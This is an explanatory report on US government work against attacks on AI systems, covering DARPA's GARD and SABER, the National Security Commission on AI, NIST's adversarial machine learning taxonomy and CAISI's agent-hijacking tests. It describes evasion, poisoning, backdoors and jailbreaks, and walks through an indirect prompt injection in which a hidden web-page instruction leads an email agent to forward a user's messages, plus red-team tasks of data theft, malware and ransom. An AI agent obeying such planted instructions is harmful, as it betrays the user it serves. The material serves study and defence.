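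His alternative was to make defenses easy to replace. If many companies built their systems on ART, a researcher who developed a defense against a new attack could quickly distribute it to all of them, the way software companies send out security updates. The plan depends on wide adoption and on volunteers and companies continuing the work. Draper expected IBM to maintain ART and Two Six to maintain Armory after DARPA's funding ended.

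On the first objective, he said that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go". Engineers can calculate how much security a longer encryption key adds, but nobody could make a similar calculation for an AI model.

Draper thought the testing tools could help policymakers in the meantime. A regulator can't sensibly require a defense without knowing how much it reduces accuracy and how much protection it gives. He suggested that insurers might want the same information about self-driving cars. GARD's tools are still free software, but the program had no power to make anyone run the tests.

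### The handover to the Pentagon

In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the military. Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art" and said the Pentagon could adapt the tools to its own needs, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

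Turek did not specify which tools the office had received or which military systems would use them. Adapting the tools for military use was also a substantial job because GARD had deliberately avoided military data. The handover gave the office tools it could use, but it didn't require the people who buy or operate a weapon to test it.

The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the office's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), while Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said it could now move faster.

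### SABER, a red team for battlefield AI

DARPA turned to military systems in March 2025 with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Draper had told Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2022 that a program related to GARD would deal with the military more specifically (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*), but it isn't clear that he meant SABER.

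SABER covers much of what GARD left out. GARD's teams defended models on public data against published attacks, while SABER's teams are to develop new attacks and try them on self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory researchers usually control all the data and can see inside the model, so their success rates may be a poor guide to how well an attack would work in combat.

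In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and that an enemy could also interfere with a vehicle's sensors, data links or surroundings. SABER's red team may therefore combine adversarial examples with ordinary hacking and electronic warfare, such as jamming. GARD had excluded conventional computer security to keep its research question clear, but it makes little difference to a commander whether a vehicle failed because of a sticker or a hacked data link.

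DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the program to "discriminative AI", meaning models that classify or detect things. SABER therefore excludes large language models and does not address prompt injection. Bastian reasoned that companies were already attacking their own language models to find weaknesses but were paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield equipment.

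The plan had four stages over 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in a series of exercises, learning from each one. It would then do the same with drones, and finish by writing up its methods for others in the military to use. The partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

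DARPA began awarding SABER contracts about a year after it launched the program. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on February 1, 2026, according to a copy of the award notice on the procurement website BidPulsar. BAE Systems won $3.9 million the same month, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). On May 4, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests on ground vehicles and helicopter-type aircraft. If that contract runs its full term, SABER's work will continue into 2028.

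## What did the National Security Commission on AI say about attacks on AI, and what followed?

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) told the president and Congress that attacks on AI systems were already happening and that the government had no uniform effort to protect against them. It recommended a national assurance framework, dedicated red teams, more research money, and standards and metrics from NIST. NIST has since published voluntary guidance, partly because Congress had already ordered it to. The other recommendations led to partial measures at most, and Congress never approved the research budget the commission wanted.

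### Who sat on the commission

Congress set up the commission through the defense policy act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members, who worked by consensus. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Jason Matheny, the former head of IARPA. Several commissioners came from companies that sold computing services to the government, and one of the commission's main themes was that agencies should adopt AI faster.

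Ylli Bajraktari, who had worked at the Pentagon and the White House, ran the commission's staff of more than 130. Siva Kumar and Anderson write in *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, that the final report was 756 pages long. The commission closed in October 2021, so it had little time to press agencies to follow its advice.

### An enemy in one chapter, a defect in another

Attacks on AI come up in two places in the report, and the commission treated them differently in each.

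NSCAI's opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists five threats to the United States: AI-enabled propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyber attacks, "adversarial AI", and AI-enabled biotechnology. Adversarial AI is the only one that targets AI systems. The commission mentioned evasion, data poisoning, model copying, and attacks through ordinary software flaws. It wrote that "the threat is not hypothetical" and that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated protection as an afterthought.

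The commission recommended a National AI Assurance Framework, under which every agency would work out how an attacker could target its key AI systems and how to defend them. It also recommended dedicated red teams that would try to break those systems. Because few people had the skills, it said that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "should consider" government-wide groups of red-team experts who could work on many projects.

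That wording was weaker than a proposal the commission cited in support. In October 2020, Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, and her co-authors had called for a single national red team that would be independent of the projects it tested and able to imitate enemy attacks realistically.

NSCAI's seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is about whether officials can rely on AI. Under the heading "Robust and Reliable AI", the commission grouped vulnerability to attack with brittleness (failure in conditions at the edge of what a system can handle) and unwanted bias. It asked for more federal research on "AI security and robustness". It also wanted engineers to design systems that limit the damage when one part fails, for example by checking input data before using it and watching for anomalies. In a footnote, it warned that monitoring tools need protection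 too, since a spy could tamper with them.

The chapter also covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the US government's term for checking that a system works as intended. The commission found that agencies had no common metrics for TEVV. It asked NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools.

The two chapters could lead an agency to fund different work. An agency worried about enemies would pay for research on attacks, while one that wanted "robustness" in the seventh chapter's broad sense could pay for models that work better in fog and never test them against an attacker. DARPA had avoided this problem in GARD by excluding ordinary noise from the program, but the commission did not say how to divide the money.

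The commission also defined "assurance" in two ways. In a footnote to the opening chapter, it defined AI assurance as the science of protecting AI from attack. In the seventh chapter, it used an international engineering standard's definition, "grounds for justified confidence", which covers every reason a system might fail. An official setting up an "assurance framework" could choose either meaning.

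### How the passage grew

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) covered the subject much more briefly. The commission predicted that attackers would use "counter-AI" techniques to pollute data, trick models or extract information from them, and wrote that military and intelligence systems had to "withstand a siege of adversarial attacks". A technical appendix explained data poisoning and small changes to inputs. The commission made no formal recommendation on the subject, because it was not yet ready to make final recommendations on any topic.

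The commission had asked outsiders for ideas, and in one reply, *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) urged the national security agencies to put the security of machine learning first. The commission ranked security lower. Two of its seven guiding principles were American leadership in AI and the urgent adoption of AI for defense, while security appeared as a requirement for successful adoption.

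In 2020 the commission issued recommendations every quarter, partly to have them ready when Congress wrote its yearly defense and budget laws. The March memo, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, dealt with research funding in general. The commission wanted to double non-defense AI research funding to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021, and Work favored doubling it again the next year, according to C4ISRNET's *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020).

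The July memo, NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, came closer to addressing the problem. The commission asked the Pentagon to establish an AI testing framework, develop tools for building test beds, and evaluate commercial AI products before using them. The memo also contained advice on turning ethical principles into engineering practice, which the commission published separately as *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). VentureBeat's *Tech execs urge Washington to accelerate AI adoption for national security* (2020) reported that Horvitz presented this work at a public meeting where the commissioners unanimously approved the recommendations. Chapter 7 of the final report largely summarizes *Key Considerations*. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) followed in October with 66 recommendations.

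The passage on adversarial AI was essentially finished by January 2021. Its text, two recommendations and footnotes in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) match the final version almost word for word.

The biggest change since 2019 was that the commission went from predicting attacks to reporting them. It wrote in the interim report that AI systems "will be under constant stress" from attackers, and in the draft and final reports that attacks "are happening". Its new sources by then were a Microsoft interview study, a Microsoft blog post, and a public catalog of attack techniques and cases that MITRE and Microsoft had helped to create.

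### Only three of 28 organizations

The commission reported that only three of 28 organizations had "the right tools in place to secure their ML systems". The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft.

They interviewed two people at each organization, the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in small organizations these were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and the rest ranged from banks to a food processing company. All had fairly mature investments in machine learning. The interviewers asked whether the organization secured its machine learning systems, and which of 11 kinds of attack would hurt it most.

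Three organizations said they secured their systems and 22 said they did not. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in their introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, counting those three as a no. The commission evidently took its number from that introduction, but the correct figure is three of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer.

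That changes the share only from 11 to 12 percent. But the commission used the statistic to describe how unprepared the government was, even though the sample had just four government bodies and the statistic includes an answer from only one of them.

The study also has smaller problems. The paper's counts of organizations by type add up to 29, not 28, and so do the answers about the worst attack, although each organization could pick only one. The study left out startups, and most of the organizations were based in the United States or Europe. Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that the sample might not represent industry as a whole.

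Most of these flaws don't undermine the main finding. The sample leaned toward organizations with strong reasons to care about security, and if they lack tools for protecting their models, other organizations probably do too. Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular software for building models was already hardened against attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a later interview study by Boenisch and colleagues that also found low awareness among practitioners, who prioritized making their systems work.

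The study is much weaker evidence about military risk. Ten organizations chose data poisoning as the worst attack, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as stickers on signs. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because none of the organizations had products like cars or drones, both of which an army has.

A lack of tools also doesn't show that attacks are common. One security analyst in the study was more worried about malware and deceptive emails, and thought attacks on machine learning were "futuristic". That may have been sensible for a company with a limited budget. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones.

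The commission also relied heavily on one researcher, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, whose work appears in three of the seven footnotes to the passage. He led the interview study and co-wrote the Microsoft blog post, which the commission cited both as proof that attacks were happening and in describing existing efforts to catalog them. In their book, Siva Kumar and Anderson then quoted the commission's statement that the threat "is not hypothetical" to support their own warning. A reader could easily mistake the book and the commission for independent sources, but the commission had based its statement on Siva Kumar's post.

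### Less than one percent of research money

The commission supported its complaint about "inadequate investment" with a remark by one of its own members, who estimated that less than 1 percent of AI research and development money went to security.

Matheny, who was already on the commission, made the claim on September 4, 2019, during a panel discussion at an intelligence conference. Strout reported it six days later in the trade publication C4ISRNET but included no data or explanation of how Matheny had arrived at it.

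The remark gained authority as others repeated it. Two months later, the commission wrote in its interim report that "a very small percentage" of AI research went to defense against attacks. It cited Strout's article and named GARD and TrojAI as exceptions. A footnote in the January 2021 draft and the final report reads "It has been estimated that less than 1%" and does not name Matheny. It cites the same article, but as a publication of CSET, Matheny's research center, which had posted it on its website, so the footnote looks like a reference to the center's research. In CSET's *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, a colleague of Matheny's gave the figure as "only around 1%", again without data.

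Nobody outside the government could have checked the number properly, because the total was unknown. NSCAI wrote in the notes to its interim report that there was no definitive figure for government spending on AI research in earlier years, and that defense and intelligence agencies did not publish their spending.

Matheny's figure can still be checked roughly against federal budget requests. The government asked for $973 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020, and C4ISRNET put the Pentagon's request for AI development in 2021 at about $800 million. One percent of the combined total is about $18 million. GARD alone was due to get $10 million in 2024, so two programs of that size would have exceeded 1 percent. Matheny's figure was probably in the right range for the government, but the true share could easily have been two or three times as high. If he also meant private companies,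 which spent far more on AI, we have no good way to test the figure.

The commission presented a guess by Matheny, who knew the field well, as if it were a measurement. The conclusion that security received little money is still plausible.

### What Congress and the agencies did

Siva Kumar and Anderson write that Congress put more than 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense policy act for fiscal year 2021. They attribute these to the final report, but the act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission published that report, so the provisions must have come from the 2020 memos. Those memos covered subjects from hiring to export controls, so the total doesn't show how much Congress did about attacks on AI.

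The request to NIST had the clearest result. The same act ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, with security and robustness on its list of desirable properties, and NIST published the framework in January 2023. The order came before the commission's final report, so the report can't have caused it, though the commission's earlier work may have helped. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is also voluntary, cites the final report for its advice on attesting the origin of data and models so that users can tell whether someone has tampered with them.

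The National AI Assurance Framework did not appear in the form the commission described, in which every agency would apply its own analysis of threats. Agencies can use NIST's guidance and the MITRE catalog. In September 2023, the National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center, which advises on protecting AI systems. These sources cover much of the technical content the commission had in mind, but each agency decides how much of it to use.

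The Pentagon gave "assurance" an official place when Jane Pinelis, who had led AI testing at its Joint AI Center, became its chief of AI assurance. She used the term in its broader sense, meaning confidence that a system does what it should, including when someone attacks it. Siva Kumar and Anderson credit the commission with persuading Congress to give experts like her more resources. They offer little evidence, and they give the size of the 2021 defense act as $740.5 million when it was $740.5 billion, so the claim needs better support.

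Progress on red teams was uneven. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful AI models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government, and told NIST to write guidelines for such testing. The order went beyond the commission's recommendation by covering private companies, but it did not create the shared teams of government experts that the commission wanted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. DARPA's SABER red team came only in 2025, as part of a research program with an end date. Reese and colleagues, reporting on TrojAI, were still calling for dedicated red teams in 2026.

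The commission had the least success with its request for research money. Its final report raised the goal for non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed that figure in 2024, but Congress never came close to providing it. The commission did not say what share should go to security, so even the full amount would not have guaranteed any money for it. For comparison, the three reported SABER contracts total $12.6 million.

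According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, agencies as different as Veterans Affairs and the Internal Revenue Service had responded to the commission's call to adopt AI by 2023, but very few government bodies or companies had invested in securing the systems.

The commission had warned that these goals would conflict, because officials would not use systems they could not trust. Some evidence suggests this has happened with AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf and so can do more damage if an attacker takes control of them. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, quotes NIST's AI center as stating in 2026 that concerns about the security of agents in federal agencies "hinder adoption today".

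## How did NIST turn the research into an official vocabulary?

NIST sorted the research literature into a taxonomy that names each kind of attack and groups it with related ones. The first draft, from 2019, never became final, and a new draft by different authors replaced it in 2023. The current edition, from March 2025, covers chatbots and AI agents as well as classifiers, and gives each kind of attack a number that other documents can cite. It acknowledges that most defenses come with no guarantee, and it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept.

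### The 2019 draft

In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) set out to standardize the field's terms. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST and her four co-authors at MITRE. They searched by keyword for surveys of the field, read more than a dozen, and looked for the themes and terms that most of the surveys shared.

Tabassi and colleagues arranged the results under three headings: attacks, defenses and consequences. The headings follow NIST's general guide to risk assessment, in which an organization looks for threats, weaknesses and the harm that could follow. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of what the attacker intended. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from intent because the harm also depends on the defense and an attack may not do what the attacker hoped.

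NIST's taxonomy listed evasion and "oracle" attacks as attacks on finished models. In an oracle attack, someone queries a model to copy it or to learn about its training data. The taxonomy left out accidental problems such as design flaws and biased data. DARPA had made a similar distinction for GARD earlier that year, but the National Security Commission later grouped attacks, brittleness and bias together.

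### What the Software Engineering Institute objected to

NIST took comments until December 16, 2019. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that works largely for the Pentagon, published its reply the next month. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos welcomed the project but thought NIST had adopted the narrow interests of academic papers along with their terms.

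Their main example was a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a picture of each one. One building owner installs it at a locked door to catch anyone who slips in behind a person with a badge. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in line and plan its staffing. If the model tends to miss people in winter hats, an intruder can exploit that at the door. In the pharmacy, the manager only gets a slightly wrong count, even if someone designed the hat to fool the model. Saving pictures, by contrast, helps the building's owner check who came in but violates the privacy of the pharmacy's customers.

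The SEI researchers concluded that a model can be judged secure or insecure only against a security policy, a written statement of what an organization wants to protect. NIST's draft did not use this idea.

They also thought the draft covered too little of a working system. For example, an organization may regularly run benchmark data through its model to check that the model still works. The draft had a name for tampering with that data to make a working model look broken, which could lead the owner to waste money retraining it. It had no name for tampering with the data to make a failing model look healthy, which is worse for an intelligence agency that relies on the model's output.

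Their other complaints were about definitions. Tabassi and colleagues had defined poisoning as an attack that increases the number of misclassified inputs, which excluded attacks on models that don't classify, such as those that group unlabeled data. They had also used common security words, including "attack" and "privacy", in ways that conflicted with NIST's own cybersecurity glossary.

### New authors and a second branch

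NIST's cybersecurity center was still reviewing the comments on the draft in December 2020, according to an archived copy of NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*. On March 8, 2023, NIST withdrew the draft and published a new one by Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University.

| Version | Where the authors worked | What it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
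| October 2019 draft | NIST, MITRE | Attacks, defenses and consequences, mostly for classifiers | Withdrawn in March 2023 |
| March 2023 draft | NIST, Northeastern University | Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks | Replaced |
| January 2024 edition | The same, plus Robust Intelligence | Added a branch for generative AI, including prompt injection | Replaced |
| March 2025 edition | NIST, Northeastern, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute | Added a numbered index and AI agents, and expanded the generative branch | Current |

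The largest change came in January 2024, when NIST made prompt injection an official category and stopped treating all attacks as attacks on classifiers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over a year earlier, and people had quickly found that they could get chatbots to ignore their instructions.

Two of the authors came from Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security products and that Cisco later bought. Cisco has since described the 2025 edition on its blog as a "transatlantic partnership" to which it contributed. One of the two authors, Hyrum Anderson, also wrote the 2023 book on AI security with Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, whose research the National Security Commission had relied on. An AI security company gains when customers worry about attacks, but it also gains when they trust the available defenses, which the taxonomy strongly criticizes.

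The new authors fixed most of the definitions the SEI had criticized. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which can apply to any kind of model. Poisoning now means interfering with a model during training, whatever the result. They also made the attacker's goal one of the main ways to sort attacks and included attacks through suppliers and source code, which makes the scheme fit working systems better. The field had broadened greatly by then, so NIST might have made these changes without the SEI's comments.

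Other objections still apply. The glossary has no entry for "security policy", and the index has none for tampering with benchmark data to hide a model's failure. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the computers that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity guides. They acknowledge that a security specialist would call stealing a model a breach of confidentiality, but they classify it under "privacy" because researchers in the field do. So a security officer and a machine learning engineer can still use the same word for different things.

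### How the 2025 scheme works

The scheme describes an attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The type of system comes first because some of the options in the other dimensions depend on it. *Predictive AI* assigns labels or numbers to its inputs, as a spam filter does. *Generative AI* produces text, images or other content.

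| Dimension | Options for predictive AI | Options for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training or deployment |
| Goal | Damage availability, integrity or privacy | The same, or enable misuse |
| Capability | Control of training data, the model, its inputs or its source code; query access; a limit on labels | Control of training data, the model or outside resources; query access |
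| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | White-box, gray-box or black-box |

An attack on *availability* keeps other people from using the system. For instance, poisoned data can make a model too inaccurate to be useful, and some inputs force a model to use far more time and energy than usual. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce what the attacker wants.

An attack on *privacy* extracts information about the model or its data. In *membership inference*, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, this alone can reveal someone's diagnosis. Training lowers the model's loss on training examples, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low.

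*Misuse* applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets past the owner's restrictions on the system's output, such as a rule against helping with crimes. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to do this.

The capabilities are mostly self-explanatory, except for the "label limit", which restricts the attacker. Someone who uploads a file to a malware-scanning service controls the file, but antivirus software decides whether to label it as malicious. If the service trains its model on such files, the attacker has to poison the model without choosing any labels. Such an attack is harder but more realistic than one in which the attacker controls everything.

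Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they recommend testing defenses with white-box attacks because a defense should face an attacker who knows everything about it.

### What the numbers are for

The index assigns 23 numbers to individual kinds of attack, some of which appear in both branches. Evasion is NISTAML.022, backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023 and model extraction is NISTAML.031. The first two digits after the point show the broader group: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain attacks.

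In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said that the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. In his slides he calls the document "the standard", although it is voluntary guidance. A company could still write the index numbers into a contract so that a supplier would know which attacks to test for.

The numbering is not fully consistent. Indirect prompt injection is always numbered NISTAML.015, although the index lists it under integrity and privacy as well as availability. A reader who sees only the number would assume that the attacker wants to disrupt a service. Group 05 overlaps with the others because the supply chain is a route for an attack, not a goal. Two more numbers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, appear in the text but not in the index. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged on its web page for the taxonomy by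 Vassilev and colleagues that the first page of the index contained an error, and said it might correct it in a later version. The page lists no newer edition.

Organizations outside NIST do not always use its definitions. In its brief on AI agents, the America First Policy Institute uses "AI model poisoning" for any attack that compromises a model during training. NIST calls that a "poisoning attack" and reserves "model poisoning" for attacks that change the model directly. The difference matters to defenders because cleaning the training data does not stop an attacker who edits the weights.

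### Classifying a sticker on a road sign

The black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign are easy to place in the scheme:

1. The target assigns a label to an image, so it is a predictive system.
2. Its training is over and its weights are fixed, so the attack takes place at deployment.
3. The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45", so the goal is to damage integrity.
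4. The attacker can change what the camera sees but not the training data or the model. NIST calls this capability "testing data control".
5. The researchers computed the pattern with full knowledge of the model, so it is a white-box attack.

This attack is evasion (NISTAML.022). If the attacker had only query access, meaning they could send pictures to the model and see its answers, it would be black-box evasion (NISTAML.025).

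The yellow square sticker in the BadNets experiment also produced a speed-limit label, but only because researchers had put it into the training data beforehand, which makes the attack backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) under NIST's taxonomy. In most such attacks, the attacker needs control of both the training data and the later input. Someone who finds a sticker on a sign can't tell from the sticker alone whether the attack is evasion or backdoor poisoning. Adversarial training may help against evasion, but a backdoor calls for checking where the data came from or replacing the model.

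### Classifying an instruction hidden in a web page

Suppose a user asks an AI agent with access to their email to summarize a web page. Someone has added an instruction to the page, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest messages to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

The agent uses a language model to write text and choose actions, so it is a generative system. The attack happens at deployment. The attacker never talks to the agent and only needs to edit a page that the agent will read, a capability NIST calls "resource control". If the attacker knows nothing about the model, this is a black-box attack. These facts make it indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015. The attacker wants the user's messages, so the goal is to damage privacy, and the leak is classified separately as compromising connected resources, NISTAML.039.

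A different hidden line would change the attack's goal. An instruction to recommend a fraudulent product would damage integrity, and an instruction not to use the search tool would damage availability. In each case the victim is usually the person using the agent, whereas in a *direct* prompt injection the user is the attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page through the same channel. The model can't reliably identify which parts are instructions. The researchers compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form.

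NIST defines adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. The sticker fits this definition because the attacker has to calculate a pattern that shifts the model's output. The hidden line fits less clearly, since it can be a plain English sentence that requires no calculation. Grouping the two still makes sense because both are hard to repair. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them inside a language model, which learned from examples how to respond to text and may always respond to some of it wrongly.

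### What NIST concedes about defenses

Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning methods in wide use, so developers mostly adopt defenses because they seem to work. Many of these defenses soon fail. One group of researchers got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 defenses by designing a separate attack for each.

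Three defenses against evasion have held up better. One is adversarial training, although it requires more computing and reduces accuracy. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the answer that the model gives most often. For some inputs, this method provides a proof that no change below a certain size can flip the answer. *Formal verification* can provide a similar proof by analyzing the network's calculations directly, but it is too slow for the largest models.

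These proofs cover less than a buyer might think. A randomized smoothing proof covers changes up to a certain combined size, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. For a picture with 150,000 values between 0 and 1, a proof might cover any change with a combined size of up to 0.5. If an attacker changes every value equally, that proof covers changes of only up to about 0.0013 per value. It does not cover a sticker that fills one percent of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5, because that change has a combined size of about 19.

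The strongest guarantees protect the privacy of training data. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. A number called ε (unrelated to the limit on adversarial changes) sets the strength of the protection. In the basic definition, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census release used an ε of 19.61, for which the factor is more than 300 million. Such a loose guarantee rules out very little in the worst case, though the real leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also attack their own models to measure the leakage.

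Theory also limits what future defenses can do. Detecting an adversarial example is about as hard as classifying it correctly, so building a detector doesn't make the problem much easier. Other researchers have described backdoors that, in theory, no inspection could find. Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown such backdoors to be practical. If someone does, programs like TrojAI, which tried to detect backdoors in finished models, will be unable to find some of them, however good the software is.

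Vassilev and colleagues describe how making a model more robust can make it less accurate or less fair, or make its decisions harder to understand. They suggest discarding any design if another is better on one property and no worse on the rest. That usually leaves several candidates. In Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models, for example, the best undefended model was more accurate on untouched images, but the most robust one withstood far more attacks. The choice between them depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

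NIST gives no advice on that choice. Vassilev and colleagues write that they "deliberately" leave aside how organizations should decide whether to use a system, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the application. The SEI's camera example supports their reasoning, since the same flaw is serious at a locked door but trivial in a pharmacy. Still, an official who has to approve a system can learn from the taxonomy which attacks are possible and which defenses are weak, but not what level of risk should rule the system out.

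NIST advises developers to assume that defenses against prompt injection will fail. It found that current models remained "highly vulnerable" to direct attacks and that no defense fully protected against indirect ones. It therefore recommends limiting what a compromised model can do, for example by using separate models with different permissions, so that the one that reads web pages can't send email.

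### How easily attackers hijack agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured the severity of *agent hijacking*, its term for a type of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It published its first results in January 2025, two months before the current taxonomy appeared, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It updated the results page that December.

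CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Each test gives an agent an ordinary task, such as answering an email, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

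The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had a red team write new attacks for this model. The team developed them on some tasks in a simulated office and tested them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings.

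A developer who tested only with published attacks, as GARD's teams did, would have concluded that the agent was fairly safe. CAISI's result covers only one model, which is now two years old, so readers can infer little about current agents from the exact numbers.

CAISI also looked at five attack tasks separately, because an average can hide large differences in harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent. The attack with the malicious program worked often. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but would do much more damage than sending a harmless email.

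A language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so CAISI repeated every attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80 percent rate suggests that the agent resisted some attacks very consistently, while the outcome of many others depended on chance. An attacker who can send 25 emails for free would benefit whenever the outcome depends on chance.

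A public competition later extended the testing to 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. The security company Gray Swan hosted the contest. Its own account, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026), reports 464 people and more than 272,000 attempts, and adds that attackers also had to keep the user from noticing.

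One success per model is easy to reach with about 20,000 attempts on each, and would be a success rate of only 0.005 percent. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI found that attacks succeeded much more often on some models than on others, and that more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Testers can therefore learn more by attacking a resistant model, since attacks that succeed on it are likely to work on other models.

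### The Cyber AI Profile and standards for agents

NIST has also begun to connect attacks on AI to the guidance that security departments already use. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these overlaps much with the taxonomy. The profile is voluntary, like the taxonomy, but it also suggests which security measures an organization should put first, which is some of the practical help that Vassilev and colleagues left out.

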